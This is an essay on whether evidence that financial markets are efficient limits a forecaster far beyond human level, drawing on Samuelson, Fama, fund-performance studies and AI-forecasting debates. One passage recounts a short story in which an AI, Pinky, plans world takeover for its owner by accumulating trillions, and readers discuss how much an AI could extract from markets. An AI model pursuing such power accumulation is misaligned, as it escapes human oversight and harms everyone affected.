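# Does the evidence that markets are efficient apply to a predictor far beyond human level?

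## What market efficiency means and how it is tested

The efficient market hypothesis, central to financial economics since the 1960s, is the claim that the prices of shares, bonds and other traded assets already reflect the available information. If it holds, nobody can expect to use that information to earn more than a normal reward for the risk they take. The record of professional investors fits the hypothesis fairly well. Beechey, Gruen and Vickery (2000), in *The Efficient Market Hypothesis*, a survey for the Reserve Bank of Australia, judged it approximately true that fund managers cannot systematically outperform the market. But that record covers only people using the tools of their day, so it includes no superhuman predictor, meaning a forecaster far more accurate than the best people and institutions. Writers disagree about whether such a predictor could profit in markets that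 people cannot beat. Some think competition has left too little for any forecaster to find, while others reply that competition among humans removes only the errors humans can detect. Judging between them requires knowing exactly what efficiency means and what the tests of it measure.

### How news gets into a price

Suppose a drug maker's shares will be worth $60 each if the regulator approves its new drug and $40 if the regulator refuses. Traders who think the two outcomes are equally likely will pay about $50. When the regulator announces approval, the first people to read the announcement buy from anyone still offering shares at $50. The remaining sellers ask for more, until the price is within trading costs of $60 and buying is no longer worthwhile. The earliest buyers make nearly $10 a share, while people who read the announcement after the price has risen can't profit from it. *Efficient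 Markets Hypothesis* (Lo, 2007) describes how large numbers of investors trade on even the smallest informational advantage and so eliminate the profit that attracted them.

A similar adjustment happens before the news. Suppose one trader studies the published trial results and correctly concludes that the chance of approval is 80%. The share is then worth $56 on average (0.8 × $60 + 0.2 × $40), so buying at $50 gains $6 on average, though it loses $10 one time in five. If this trader buys heavily, or others reach the same estimate, the price rises towards $56 and the expected gain disappears. A superhuman predictor would mainly bring to a market better forecasts from the same public facts, and much of the dispute is about how often a share trades at $50 when it would be worth $56 on the best attainable forecast.

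### Samuelson's theorem

In 1965 the economist Paul Samuelson gave the idea a rigorous form. Samuelson's *Proof that Properly Anticipated Prices Fluctuate Randomly* (reprinted 2015) shows that if prices already contain the best forecast, their changes must be unpredictable. The argument is easiest to follow for a futures contract, an agreement made now to buy a commodity such as wheat on a fixed later date. Fama (1970), in *Efficient Capital Markets*, sets out its starting assumption, which in symbols is

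Fₜ = E(S | Φₜ)

Here Fₜ is the price of the contract on day t, and S is the price of wheat in the ordinary market on the day the contract ends. Φₜ (the Greek letter phi) is the information set, the facts that traders may use on day t. E(S | Φₜ) is the expected value of S given those facts: the average of its possible values, each weighted by its probability. The conclusion is

E(Fₜ₊₁ | Φₜ) = Fₜ

so that tomorrow's price, Fₜ₊₁, is on average equal to today's. Mathematicians call such a series a martingale. The proof takes one step. Tomorrow's price will be tomorrow's forecast of S, and if traders today expected to raise their forecast tomorrow, they would already have grounds to raise it now.

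Suppose wheat will sell for $6 after a dry summer and $4 after a wet one, and the two are equally likely, so a contract for the wheat costs $5. Next week's weather report will put the chance of a dry summer at either 70% or 30%, with equal probability. The contract's price will then move to $5.40 or $4.60. The price is certain to change, but the average of the two possible prices is still $5.

Shareholders want a return for holding shares, so Samuelson's more general version allows a constant average percentage gain: E(Pₜ₊₁ | Φₜ) = (1 + r)Pₜ, where Pₜ is the share price and r is the normal return for one period, perhaps 0.6% a month. The price drifts upwards, and only its departures from that drift are unpredictable.

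By "properly anticipated", Samuelson meant that the price equals the correct expectation. His proof assumes this, and no theorem can establish that real traders compute that expectation. If the true chance of a dry summer is 70% but traders believe it is 50%, the contract costs $5 when it should cost $5.40, and anyone who knows the true chance can predict an average gain of 40 cents.

### Which information, and whose profit

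Fama (1970) sorted tests of efficiency by the information they use, and textbooks still follow his scheme. In the weak form, prices reflect all the information in past prices, so studying charts of the drug maker's share earns no extra return. In the semi-strong form, prices reflect all public information, including company accounts and published trial results. The strong form adds private information, such as an official's knowledge of the regulator's decision the night before. Fama called full efficiency an extreme hypothesis that nobody should expect to be literally true, and he used the three forms to find the level of information at which it fails. In 1970 he saw no important evidence against the first two forms and limited evidence against the third. In a sequel also titled *Efficient Capital Markets*, Fama (1991) accepted that company insiders have private information that prices do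 not fully reflect.

The three forms rank facts. They leave out the skill of whoever reads the facts, although Fama touched on it in 1970. Disagreement among investors does not make a market inefficient, he wrote, unless some of them can "consistently make better evaluations of available information than are implicit in market prices". By that standard a market could be efficient for decades and stop being so when a better forecaster arrived, with no change in the public facts. (Some later definitions also name the trader's models and computing power.)

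Michael Jensen added costs to the definition in 1978. In Fama's paraphrase, prices reflect information up to the point where acting on a little more of it would earn no more than it cost. This is weaker than full efficiency and much more believable, because research costs money and, as Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz argued in 1980, nobody would pay for it if prices already contained everything it could reveal. In *Anomalies and Market Efficiency*, Schwert (2002) concludes from Jensen's definition that a pattern too weak for an efficient trader to profit from has no economic significance.

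Suppose a pattern in past prices predicts that a share will rise by 0.05% tomorrow. A trader who pays 0.10% to buy and sell would lose money on it, even though the pattern is real, while a firm that pays 0.02% would make a profit. We can therefore call a market *efficient relative to a trader* if that trader cannot predict its pricing errors well enough to profit after costs. The same market on the same day can be efficient relative to a pension fund and inefficient relative to a specialist trading firm. A test on pension funds therefore does not establish whether the market is efficient relative to a superhuman predictor.

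### The joint-hypothesis problem

Profit above a normal reward for risk is measurable only with some theory of what the normal reward is. The usual starting point is the capital asset pricing model, in which the only risk that earns a reward is the tendency to rise and fall with the market as a whole. Researchers fit the equation

R − R_f = α + β(R_m − R_f) + ε

where R is the return on the share or fund, R_f the return on a safe asset such as Treasury bills, and R_m the return on the whole market. Beta (β) measures how strongly the investment moves with the market, and ε is the chance component of each period's return. Alpha (α) is what remains on average: return above what is due for the risk taken. With a safe rate of 3%, a market return of 9% and a beta of 1, an investment that returns 12% a year has an alpha of 3%.

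Another economist might argue that the investment consists of small companies, which carry a further risk, and that investors demand an extra 3% a year for bearing it. Under that model alpha is zero, so the same returns that implied an inefficient market under the first model are consistent with an efficient one. This is the joint-hypothesis problem. Every test of efficiency also tests a model of the reward for risk, and a failed test cannot show which of the two is wrong. The problem also affects how fund managers' records are judged. *The Efficient Market Hypothesis* (Franzoni, 2026), a set of lecture notes, cites a 1989 finding that funds had beaten their benchmark by 0.83%, an advantage that disappeared under a model with added risks for company size and for low price relative to book value. Fama wrote in 1991 that precise conclusions about the degree of efficiency would probably remain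 impossible.

The problem is much less serious over short periods. The market's average return is about 0.04% a day, as Franzoni notes, so the choice of risk model hardly matters in the days around an announcement. For the same reason, the problem should matter less when judging a superhuman predictor than in most of finance. Economists can argue over whether a return of 3% a year is a reward for risk, but a trader's return of 1% a day would be hard to explain that way.

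### Measuring a forecaster's edge

Alpha is hard to measure even when researchers agree on the risk model. Schwert estimated it for a fund of small American companies from January 1982 to May 2002 and got 0.20% a month, or roughly 2.4% a year, which most investors would welcome. But the t-statistic, the estimate divided by its standard error, was only 0.67, and researchers usually want about 2 before they rule out luck. With the same average and volatility, reaching 2 would have taken about 180 years of data.

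The *Sharpe ratio* relates gain to risk more directly. It is the average return above the safe interest rate, divided by the volatility of returns (their standard deviation). A portfolio that earns 6% a year above the safe rate with a volatility of 15% has a ratio of 0.4. Multiplying the annual ratio by the square root of the number of years gives the t-statistic of the average gain, so this portfolio needs 25 years to reach a t-statistic of 2. A trader with a Sharpe ratio of 2 needs one year. A small advantage can therefore go undetected for decades, while a very large one would show up quickly if somebody traded on it openly.

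*R-squared* is the proportion of the variation in returns that a forecast explains. In the early tests that Fama reviewed, it was below 1% for the short-term returns of individual shares. An R-squared of 1% means a correlation of 0.1 between forecast and outcome. Even a forecast this weak can be worth money to someone who applies it to many shares at once.

All these figures can mislead if researchers calculate them on the data that suggested the forecasting rule. If researchers try 1,000 worthless rules on one stretch of price history, using a test that passes a worthless rule 5% of the time, about 50 will seem to work. On fresh data, two or three of those 50 will pass again. The standard protection is an *out-of-sample test*, which uses data that played no part in building the rule. Franzoni gives a second reason for such tests. If profitability deserves a weight of 1 in forecasting companies'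 cash flows, but investors with a short record to learn from sensibly use 0.6, profitable companies will be underpriced. A researcher with decades of later data will see the error, though nobody at the time could have done better with the evidence available. Timmermann and Granger (2002), in *Efficient Market Hypothesis and Forecasting*, accordingly judge efficiency by whether investors could have made a profit in real time. They add that a stable pattern tends to disappear once many investors have found it.

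### Wrong prices that are hard to exploit

People often confuse two claims about market efficiency. The economist Richard Thaler separated them in a debate reported by Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine. The first, "no free lunch," is that prices are unpredictable enough that making money from them is hard, which Thaler thought largely true. The second, "the price is right," is that prices match the real worth of the assets. If prices are right, there is nothing to exploit, but prices can also be hard to exploit when they are wrong, and a model that Fama takes from Robert Shiller and Lawrence Summers shows why.

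Suppose a share has a constant true value of $100 and its price wanders around that value, with 2% of any gap closing in an average month. (The figures are illustrative.) At that rate, half of a gap remains after almost three years. Because the true value is constant, every movement in the price is error. If the price is $120, it is expected to fall by 40 cents over the next month, which is 2% of the $20 gap. If $20 is a typical gap, the price also moves at random by about $4 a month, so a forecast based on the exact true value would have an R-squared of 1%. Forecasts based on past prices would do even worse, since the correlation between one month's change and the next is about −0.01. A researcher who tested for that correlation would probably report a random walk.

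A trader who knew the true value could sell the share short, which means borrowing it, selling it and buying it back later. The expected gain of 40 cents against swings of $4 gives a Sharpe ratio of about 0.1 a month, or 0.35 a year, before the fee for borrowing the share. That is a poor bet if the trader has found only one such share. With 100 such shares whose mispricings moved independently, the ratio would be ten times as high. Real mispricings tend to move together, so the increase would be smaller, but a wrong price is still easier to exploit when the same trader can find many others.

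Correcting a mispricing can depend on short selling. Thaler (1999), in *The End of Behavioral Finance*, imagines two assets of equal worth that nobody can convert into one another, and a group of investors who wrongly prefer the first. The two prices will match only if those investors don't control too much of the money and short selling costs nothing. If either condition fails, the investors who recognize the error may be unable to correct it, even together.

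Beechey and colleagues report evidence on both halves of Thaler's distinction. They list as roughly true that fund managers fail to beat the market, and they also report that prices at times appear badly out of line with economic fundamentals for long periods. The second finding is open to the joint-hypothesis objection, because a slow swing in the return that investors rationally demand would move prices in the same way as a slow swing in their mistakes. The first finding limits how much fund managers could have profited with their own forecasts and costs, but it doesn't limit how wrong prices were.

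## The case that market efficiency limits any forecaster

People who doubt that anyone, however intelligent, could become very rich by prediction need more evidence than the record of fund managers, and they rely on four points. A market price already combines what many traders know. Much of what will move the price next has not happened yet. Each profitable trade pushes the price towards its proper value, which leaves less profit for the next trade. Among people, greater skill seems to earn only slightly higher returns. Hardly anyone defends all four points together, and the best-known statement of a ceiling on forecasting is about elections, not shares.

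### A price pools what many traders know

A newcomer to a market has to improve on the price, which is much harder than improving on a typical trader. Suppose 10,000 people each estimate what a share is worth, each typically misses by $10, and their mistakes are independent. Averaging n such estimates divides the typical error by √n, so the market's average misses by only about 10 cents. A newcomer who typically misses by $1 is ten times as accurate as any of these people but still has ten times the error of their average.

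The newcomer can also see the price and would do best to average it with the private estimate, weighting each in inverse proportion to its squared error. This gives the private estimate a weight of about 1%. If the private estimate differs from the price by $1, the combined estimate differs from the price by about one cent, and few traders could cover their costs with so small a difference.

But this depends on the mistakes being independent. Traders read the same reports and use the same rules of thumb, so their errors are correlated. With a correlation of just 0.04 between any two traders' errors, the average would miss by about $2 however many people took part, and the newcomer's estimate should get a weight of 80%. Pooling works well for scattered facts, such as what each farmer knows about one field or each shop manager about last week's sales, but it doesn't correct misconceptions that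 most traders share. A superhuman predictor would presumably find its best opportunities in those shared misconceptions.

The newcomer's rivals may have similar tools. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor deny that AI is in any useful sense more intelligent than people acting with its help. If they are right, traders would adopt each improvement in forecasting as it appeared, and prices would already reflect the forecasts of similar machines. That is a good reason to doubt that a widely sold forecasting system would make its buyers rich, but a weaker reason to doubt that a system well ahead of all others could make its owner rich before they caught up.

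### Much of what will move a price has not happened yet

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that forecasting has a ceiling. They write that some fields, such as forecasting, have a high "irreducible error", meaning error that comes from chance in the events themselves, and that "human performance is essentially near that limit". They predict that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events, particularly if the humans work in teams with simple automated tools. They think chess is different because slow calculation severely handicaps human players. They concede that it is unclear how much to allow for lesser human failings, such as stating probabilities that do not match how often things happen.

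The academic Daniel Bloch argues in *Why AI will never predict financial markets* that "AI will always fall short" at this task because machine learning's statistical methods cannot capture the laws behind price swings. That limit applies to machine learning and would not by itself constrain a forecaster that used other methods. Daniel Reeves makes a claim about prediction in general. In AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* (2026), he says he thinks that "most predictions are about as hard as predicting next month's weather", and he expects AI to become only slightly better than the best people. But he is talking about the next couple of years, and he adds in a footnote that "maybe all bets are off for an actual superintelligence".

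Reeves relies partly on a 2010 study he wrote with Sharad Goel and others, which found that prediction markets, where people bet on future events, were only slightly more accurate than simple statistical models. The blogger Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (2026), where he says the markets reduced typical error by 3% for sport and 6% for film revenues. He objects that sports leagues use salary caps and player drafts to keep teams evenly matched, so there is little for anyone to predict. Goel, Reeves and their coauthors had anticipated this objection and looked separately at American football games between a team with a winning record and one with a losing record. In those games, the typical error was 13.0 points for one betting market, 13.2 for the Las Vegas odds and 13.5 for a model that used only home advantage and past results.

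World politics seems easier to predict than football. Alexander compares the two with the Brier score, the average squared error of a forecaster's probabilities. Prediction markets on football scored 0.04 better than a constant guess of 50%. Professional forecasters scored 0.13 better than that guess on the mainly geopolitical questions of the forecasting site Metaculus.

Share prices are more like football results, which leagues deliberately make hard to predict by keeping contests close. Traders do something similar unintentionally, because their competition removes whatever they can foresee from future price changes. The remaining changes look random to those traders, even if a better forecaster could predict some of them. Existing traders' failure to predict returns therefore cannot show that they are near the limit of what can be predicted.

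A low limit on how certain a forecaster can be would not rule out large profits either. In the drug maker example, the share will be worth $60 or $40 after the regulator's decision. If the market always puts the chance of each outcome at 50%, and the best attainable forecast is always 80% confident of one of them, the better forecaster is still wrong one time in five. Yet its forecasts explain 36% of the variation in the share's move on the day of the decision, compared with less than 1% of the variation in short-term returns in the early tests that Fama reviewed. Everyone in the dispute accepts that some uncertainty is irreducible, but they disagree about how far prices are from the best possible forecast.

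### Trading on a mispricing uses it up

In 2021 John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment, published a short story that assumes the stock market is fairly efficient even for an advanced AI. In the story, a program called Pinky plans to take over the world for its owner. Stock trading is only a small part of the plan, because the market is too efficient and the starting capital too small. Pinky plans to earn its first trillions by replacing call centres, media companies and software firms. The story illustrates the view but is not evidence for it, since Wentworth said he does not believe the scenario and wrote it to explore what might hold an AI back if thinking were no longer the main constraint.

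One reader objected that a capable AI might make 2% a day by anticipating other traders. At that rate, $1 million would grow to $141 million after one year of 250 trading days, $20 billion after two years, and $2.8 trillion after three. Wentworth agreed that an AI could earn such returns with a small account, but he thought it would be much harder with larger sums. Another reader explained that the AI's own buying would raise the price.

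The limit is easy to calculate if the price rises in proportion to the number of shares bought. Let g be the gap between the price and the better forecast, and let λ be the rise in price per share bought. A buyer of q shares pays on average λq/2 more than the starting price, so

expected profit = gq − λq²/2

The expected profit is largest when q = g/λ. The price has then reached the forecast, and the profit is g²/2λ. Suppose a trader values the drug maker's share at $56 when the price is $50, and every 100,000 shares bought adds $1 to the price. The trader can buy 600,000 shares for an expected gain of $1.8 million. Another billion dollars of capital would not increase that gain, but better knowledge would. A forecaster who knew that approval was certain would value the share at $60, which is $10 above the price, and could make $5 million.

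The reply in the same discussion was that a machine can repeat the search. Two hedge funds with ten employees each are no more intelligent than one, but they can research twice as many companies, and an AI can likewise expand by running on more hardware. Rivals would struggle to copy its methods. On this view, the opportunities would run out only when the whole market priced shares as well as the machine did, and by then the machine would probably be doing a large part of all trading. At $1.8 million each, one such find per trading day would bring in $450 million a year, and a hundred a day $45 billion.

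The reader who had raised the problem answered that the machine can profit only if it finds securities whose prices other people will soon move in a direction it can predict. This reader thought that most prices move by chance or in patterns that no algorithm can detect. The answer depends entirely on the claim about irreducible uncertainty, which would make such securities rare. If that claim is wrong, the reply succeeds. Trading uses up a mispricing, which limits the profit from each one but doesn't determine how many there are.

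A case from 2026 gives some support to both sides. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander describes a start-up founder who said that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, an American exchange for contracts on future events. The AI made this money through repeated search. A person may need hours to find and analyse one mispriced contract, whereas AI systems can bet on hundreds of markets a week. Alexander asked whether the founder could multiply the money by a similar factor again, which would have produced more than $100 billion. The founder said no, because the AI had already taken the easy money on Kalshi and owners of similar systems were starting to compete for the rest. However, Kalshi is far smaller than the stock market, so its limit is weak evidence of where the stock market's would be.

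Trading profits also have to come from somebody. Fama and French (2010), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, call this equilibrium accounting. Passive investors hold the market and earn its return before costs, so any active investor who earns more does so, dollar for dollar, at the expense of other active investors. A superhuman predictor that kept winning would drive the traders who lost to it into index funds, and dealers who suspected that they were trading with it would quote worse prices. Another participant in the discussion of Wentworth's story expected people to abandon options first and then almost everything else, until they traded only for long-term reasons. This would limit the predictor's profits, but only after it had taken a great deal of money from the market.

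### What skill earns among people

The remaining argument is that if the most able and best-equipped human investors do barely better than the rest, even more ability may add little.

Most professional funds do worse than an index. S&P Dow Jones Indices, which runs the S&P 500 and so has an interest in index investing, regularly counts the active funds that fall behind. Ganti, Flaherty and Didio (2026), in *SPIVA U.S. Mid-Year 2026*, report that 67% of active funds investing in large American companies trailed the S&P 500 in the first half of 2026, compared with 79% in 2025. Results over ten years are worse. S&P Dow Jones Indices' *SPIVA Europe Mid-Year 2026* (2026) reports that 94% of European equity funds fell behind. Only 5% of active funds in American large-company growth shares survived the ten years and beat their passive benchmark, according to InvestmentNews' *Active funds gained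 ground in 2026, but 75% still trail passive* (2026).

Fees are only part of the reason. S&P Dow Jones Indices' *SPIVA Institutional Scorecard Year-End 2025* reports that 67% of institutional accounts in large American companies trailed the S&P 500 in 2025, even before fees. In the first half of 2026, however, only 38% of emerging-market funds and 35% of international small-company funds trailed their benchmarks. Ganti and colleagues note that the small-company funds had a low benchmark return to beat and could gain by holding larger companies, which did better in those months. Those funds' results therefore don't necessarily mean that their market is less efficient.

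Counts of this kind would look much the same at any level of skill. If equally matched superhuman predictors replaced every active investor tomorrow, the average active dollar would still earn the market's return minus costs, by equilibrium accounting. Most funds might well trail the index, as they do now. The counts compare managers with a price that they and their rivals set, so they do not measure how a much better forecaster would do against the same rivals.

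The spread of skill between funds is more informative. Fama and French studied American equity funds from 1984 to 2006, about 1,300 on average. They simulated 10,000 sets of fund returns in which no fund had true alpha, and compared these with the real results. Before expenses, the real funds had more extreme results, both good and bad, than luck alone would produce. The results best fitted a standard deviation in true alpha of about 1.25% a year across funds. On that estimate, about 16% of funds have a true alpha above 1.25% a year and only about 2.3% above 2.5%. After expenses, true alpha was negative for most funds, if not all. As a group, the funds' alpha before expenses was close to zero, so professional managers seem to have gained almost nothing from the investors on the other side of their trades.

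Later researchers have questioned how well such tests detect skill. Harvey and Liu (2022), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, find that the simulations go wrong for funds with short histories. Some simulated versions of these funds contain too few months of data and produce extreme results by chance, which makes real skill look unremarkable. A rival method, by Robert Kosowski and colleagues, finds skill too readily. After correcting the simulations, Harvey and Liu place the evidence for outperformance between the results of the two methods. Andrikogiannopoulou and Papakonstantinou, in *Reassessing False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance*, show that another standard method classifies 65% of funds with true alphas of plus or minus 2% as having zero alpha. These corrections matter for alphas of a few percent a year, but any of the methods would very likely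 detect an alpha of 20% a year.

A fund's size can also hide its manager's skill. Jonathan Berk and Richard Green proposed in 2004 that investors put money into a skilled manager's fund until its size eliminates the advantage. A manager with an alpha of 5% on $100 million earns $5 million a year above the market, while one with 0.5% on $10 billion earns $50 million. Fama and French reject most of the model's predictions about fund returns, but the arithmetic is still a reason not to treat percentage alpha as a direct measure of forecasting ability. Mutual funds also don't include the most successful private traders, such as the Medallion fund.

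A Finnish study comes closer to measuring the return to intelligence itself. Nearly every man in Finland takes a test of mathematical, verbal and logical ability around the time he enters military service, usually at 19 or 20. In *IQ and Stock Market Trading*, Grinblatt, Keloharju and Linnainmaa (2011) matched two decades of these scores with the men's daily shareholdings and trades from 1995 to 2002. The army grades the test from 1 to 9, and about 4% of the population gets the top grade. After adjusting for wealth, high scorers' portfolios earned at least 2 percentage points a year more than those of men who scored below average. Including the effect of when each group was in the market, the gap was over 4 points. The two groups' portfolios had similar exposure to risk.

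The groups differed largely in how well they avoided mistakes. High scorers were less likely to sell their winning shares and hold on to the losers, and they made better use of losses to reduce tax. They were also less likely to buy what other individuals had just been buying. The published version, *IQ, trading behavior, and performance* (2012), reports that high scorers were also better at picking stocks, timing the market and executing trades.

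### Extending the slope beyond people

The returns of the two Finnish groups differ by a sizable 2 to 4 points a year, and extending that relationship linearly to much higher ability implies far larger differences. If the high scorers are the men with the top grade, the groups' average test scores lie about three standard deviations apart, so each standard deviation corresponds to roughly 0.7 to 1.3 points of return a year. On Fama and French's estimate for funds, the best manager in a million would have an alpha of about 6% before expenses, and someone 20 standard deviations above the mean would have 25%. These human data give an estimate of the return per standard deviation, but nobody knows how many standard deviations to assign to a machine.

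There are also reasons to doubt the straight line. The gains from avoiding mistakes are limited, since an investor who already handles losses and taxes perfectly cannot handle them any better. To the extent that the Finnish gap comes from such habits, it should stop growing near the top of the human range. Grinblatt and colleagues also found no evidence that high scorers were more likely to buy shares with rising prices, a strategy based on a well-known pattern in past returns, so their results are weak evidence of what a better reader of price patterns would earn.

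Because of trading costs, forecasting skill earns nothing until it passes a threshold. If a trade costs 0.10%, traders who can foresee gains of 0.02% and of 0.08% both earn nothing, and a researcher who studied only them would conclude that skill does not increase profits. A trader who can foresee a gain of 0.20% keeps half of it. Above that threshold, profits can rise faster than skill, because the most a trader can make from one mispricing grows with the square of the gap the trader can see between price and value.

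Computers have gone well beyond the human range in chess. When a computer first beat the world champion in 1997, a one-pawn handicap was enough to put the human ahead again. The machines' lead has since grown to about 2.4 pawns, according to Alexander, so the best human players were still well short of perfect play after centuries of competition. This does not show that forecasting has as much room for improvement, because machines can learn chess from millions of games against themselves but have only one real-world history from which to learn forecasting.

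Alexander uses this and two other precedents to estimate roughly how far AI might exceed the best human forecasters. The other two are the improvement of prediction markets over simple models and the lead of an elite forecasting team called Samotsvety over ordinary professionals. He imagines a prediction market that gives a 50% chance to an event that will happen. By his estimates, the best possible AI would on average give it a 54%, 56% or 62% chance, depending on the precedent. Alexander describes some of the underlying figures as napkin maths, and he gives about a 70% chance that AI will far surpass top humans at forecasting.

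Four percentage points sounds like support for the view that more skill adds little, but it would be worth a lot of money. Suppose the forecaster is well calibrated, so that things to which it gives a 64% chance happen 64% of the time. If p is its probability for an event that the market prices at 50%, and p averages 50% over many such events, then the average probability it gives to the outcome that actually occurs is

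½ + 2 Var(p)

where Var(p) is the variance of its forecasts. For this to equal 54%, the variance must be 0.02, which means that the forecasts typically differ from the market's by 14 percentage points. Such a forecaster could buy contracts for 50 cents that were worth about 64 cents on average, an expected gain of 28% before costs, until its own buying raised the price.

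## The case that the evidence covers only human-level competitors

Nobody has watched a forecaster far beyond human level trade in a large market, and people who think the evidence covers only human-level competitors see this as its main weakness. Writers on advanced AI have made this argument most plainly, but economists and computer scientists had included much of it in their definitions of efficiency years earlier.

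### Efficient relative to whom

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of advanced AI, stated the argument in general form. In Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, he calls an agent efficient relative to you, within some field, if you cannot systematically predict any of its errors. The agent can still be wrong, since we should not expect even a superintelligence to know the exact number of hydrogen atoms in a star. But you should not expect to know that its estimate is 10% too high, because it could follow the same reasoning you used and correct the estimate.

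Yudkowsky's main real-world example is the short-term prices of heavily traded shares. He thinks anyone who claims they can reliably predict one-month moves of 10% in the share prices of S&P 500 companies is mistaken, even though prices sometimes turn out to be badly wrong. *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests that economists would have caused less confusion by speaking of "inexploitable prices".

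The supplement uses chess to show that efficiency depends on who is looking for the errors. Magnus Carlsen, a former world champion, is efficient relative to an amateur, who should assume that his odd-looking moves are good, but not relative to Stockfish, a chess program that can find his mistakes. The amateur's failure to find a mistake is no evidence that Stockfish will fail too. In the argument about markets, the price corresponds to Carlsen and human investors to the amateur, but there is no known equivalent of Stockfish.

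Chess ratings show why contests among people cannot fill that gap. The usual formula predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings, so a 200-point lead gives an expected score of 76% whether the players are rated 1,400 and 1,200 or 2,800 and 2,600. Before strong programs existed, tournament results could rank the human players but could not show how far above the champion another player might be. The comparison with markets is imperfect because chess has no chance or hidden facts, so a stronger player can nearly always turn greater skill into wins. Some price changes may be as unpredictable as coin flips, and greater skill would not help predict those.

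A market can be efficient relative to a trader only if it is far ahead of that trader. According to the supplement, you will still spot some blunders by a chess player who is only moderately better than you. Making money requires much less than being ahead of the market on every stock. A trader whose estimates were worse than the price for 950 stocks out of 1,000 could still profit from the other 50 if the trader knew which ones they were. Similarly, a reader commented on the Arbital page that being better in every way is enough for an AI to have many important effects, but that almost none of those effects require it.

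People can occasionally find such openings too. The supplement mentions friends of its authors who made good money by foreseeing how the COVID-19 lockdowns would affect shares. Alexei Andreev, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency hedge fund Temple Capital, warned in a 2020 talk against reading much into a few such wins, since a gambler who doubles a stake on one spin at roulette has not beaten the casino. He prefers to compare traders by how much they make over a lifetime. On this view, efficiency depends on the trader's strategy, the opponents and the structure of the market. Andreev's colleague Satvik Beri added that when a market is efficient relative to you, even losing on purpose is hard, because anyone who could reliably pick losing trades could profit by doing the opposite.

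Andreev expects that a superintelligent AI with access only to public prices would outperform most human traders. That is a modest standard, since an index fund outperforms most professional traders.

### How much foresight a large return would take

Some people take it as established that a good enough superintelligence could have earned far more than 20% a year by trading the shares of one large company from 2010 to 2020. Since the normal return on such a share was surely no more than 20%, they conclude that prices were nowhere near efficient, even in the weak form. The conclusion follows if the premise is true, but they assert the premise without simulating any trades or estimating how much of the share's movement anyone could have foreseen.

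As a rough illustration of what the premise requires, suppose the share moves by 1.2% on an average day, with a daily volatility of 1.5%, and a trader bets all the money on one direction each morning. Before costs, the trader must be right on about 53.5% of days to make 20% a year, and on about 62% to double the money every year. The two sides disagree about whether public information was enough to get 62% of days right, or even 53.5%, although both figures are close enough to a coin flip to make the claim sound modest.

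The same people sometimes add that the AI would need only information that is at least a year old. This claim is harder to believe, because every other trader would have had a year to act on the same facts.

Their better argument against treating the market as superintelligent is that nobody can settle scientific questions by trading on them. If market prices were as good as the best possible forecasts on every subject, people could do this. Yudkowsky similarly observes that nobody knows how to spend $100 million on a market and get back the best design for a nuclear plant. These examples show that markets are far from the best possible reasoner in general. They are weaker evidence about how well markets forecast next month's share prices, because traders concentrate their effort on that task.

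### What the textbook formula takes for granted

In Samuelson's theorem, the price equals E(S | Φ), the average that someone would calculate after drawing every possible inference from the facts in Φ. If a market price equalled this average, no intelligence, however far beyond human level, could improve on it with the same facts. But tests of efficiency check whether particular rules or investors made a profit, not whether prices equal this average. When a market passes, the test shows only that those rules and investors did not profit.

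*Markets Are Not Random, They Are Hard to Predict* (2026) observes that "the market is efficient" is incomplete without an information set. It adds that prices can be unpredictable from public daily data yet predictable from other information, including the hidden state of the market "inferred by a superior model". This can blur the difference between having more information and drawing better inferences from the same information. If the superior model uses only public data, its inferences are part of what those data imply. A market that it can beat was therefore efficient only relative to weaker models, not relative to the public facts in Samuelson's sense.

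Timmermann and Granger dealt with this in the version of their paper published in 2004. They define efficiency relative to three things: the available facts, the available forecasting models, and the technology for searching among those models. Kahra, Schadewitz and Blevins (2005), in *Chasing Trends down Wall Street*, give the condition in symbols, which in slightly simplified form is

E[f(R*ₜ₊₁, m(zₜ), cₜ)] = 0 for every model m in Mₜ

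Here Mₜ is the set of models available on day t, and m(zₜ) is the forecast that model m makes from facts zₜ. R*ₜ₊₁ is the next risk-adjusted return, cₜ is trading costs, and f turns the forecast into a trade and its gain. The condition requires the average gain to be zero for every model available that day. Predictable patterns can therefore still occur "locally in time", as Timmermann and Granger put it, until many investors find them and trade them away.

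A method that nobody has invented yet does not belong to Mₜ. Kahra and colleagues explain that its inventor may have a "honeymoon" of profits without contradicting the hypothesis, and they compare a private model to private information. By that comparison, a superhuman predictor would be like a company insider. Fama had already accepted that insiders know things prices do not reflect, so an economist could believe markets are efficient by this definition and still expect such a predictor to make large profits.

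The definition lets a defender of efficiency explain any trader's success after the fact by saying that the trader had a model outside the set. To prevent this, a test must fix in advance which models and search methods count as available. Timmermann and Granger include both among the things a test must specify.

Barucca and Morone (2025), in *How low-cost AI universal approximators reshape market efficiency*, apply the idea to traders who all see the same facts. They call a trader efficient if the trader can work out the true probabilities of price movements and the best strategy for exploiting them. Doing this has a cost, and if only some traders can manage it, they can make predictable profits from facts that everyone has. Barucca and Morone add that mispricings could persist if investors' models were systematically unable to represent the true probabilities. They also expect cheap AI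 to make it harder for unsophisticated traders to profit.

### A market that looks random to a short memory

A simple model shows how the same market can be random to one trader and predictable to another. In *A Computational View of Market Efficiency*, Hasanhodzic, Lo and Viola (2009) call a market efficient with respect to some amount of a resource, such as time or memory, if no strategy using that amount can profit. In their model, a trader sees the last few returns and bets on whether the next one will be positive or negative. A correct bet scores 1, a wrong bet scores −1, and trading is free.

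In the smallest case, returns come in groups of three. The first two are coin flips, each +1 or −1, and the third is the first multiplied by the second. The four possible groups are equally likely:

| First return | Second return | Third return |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 |

For a trader who remembers only the last return, the third return in a group is equally likely to be +1 or −1, whether the second was +1 or −1. The first two returns in each group are independent coin flips, so this trader can expect to gain nothing on any bet. A trader who remembers the last two returns can multiply them to predict the third with certainty. This trader can win one bet in every three returns and breaks even, on average, on any bets on the other two.

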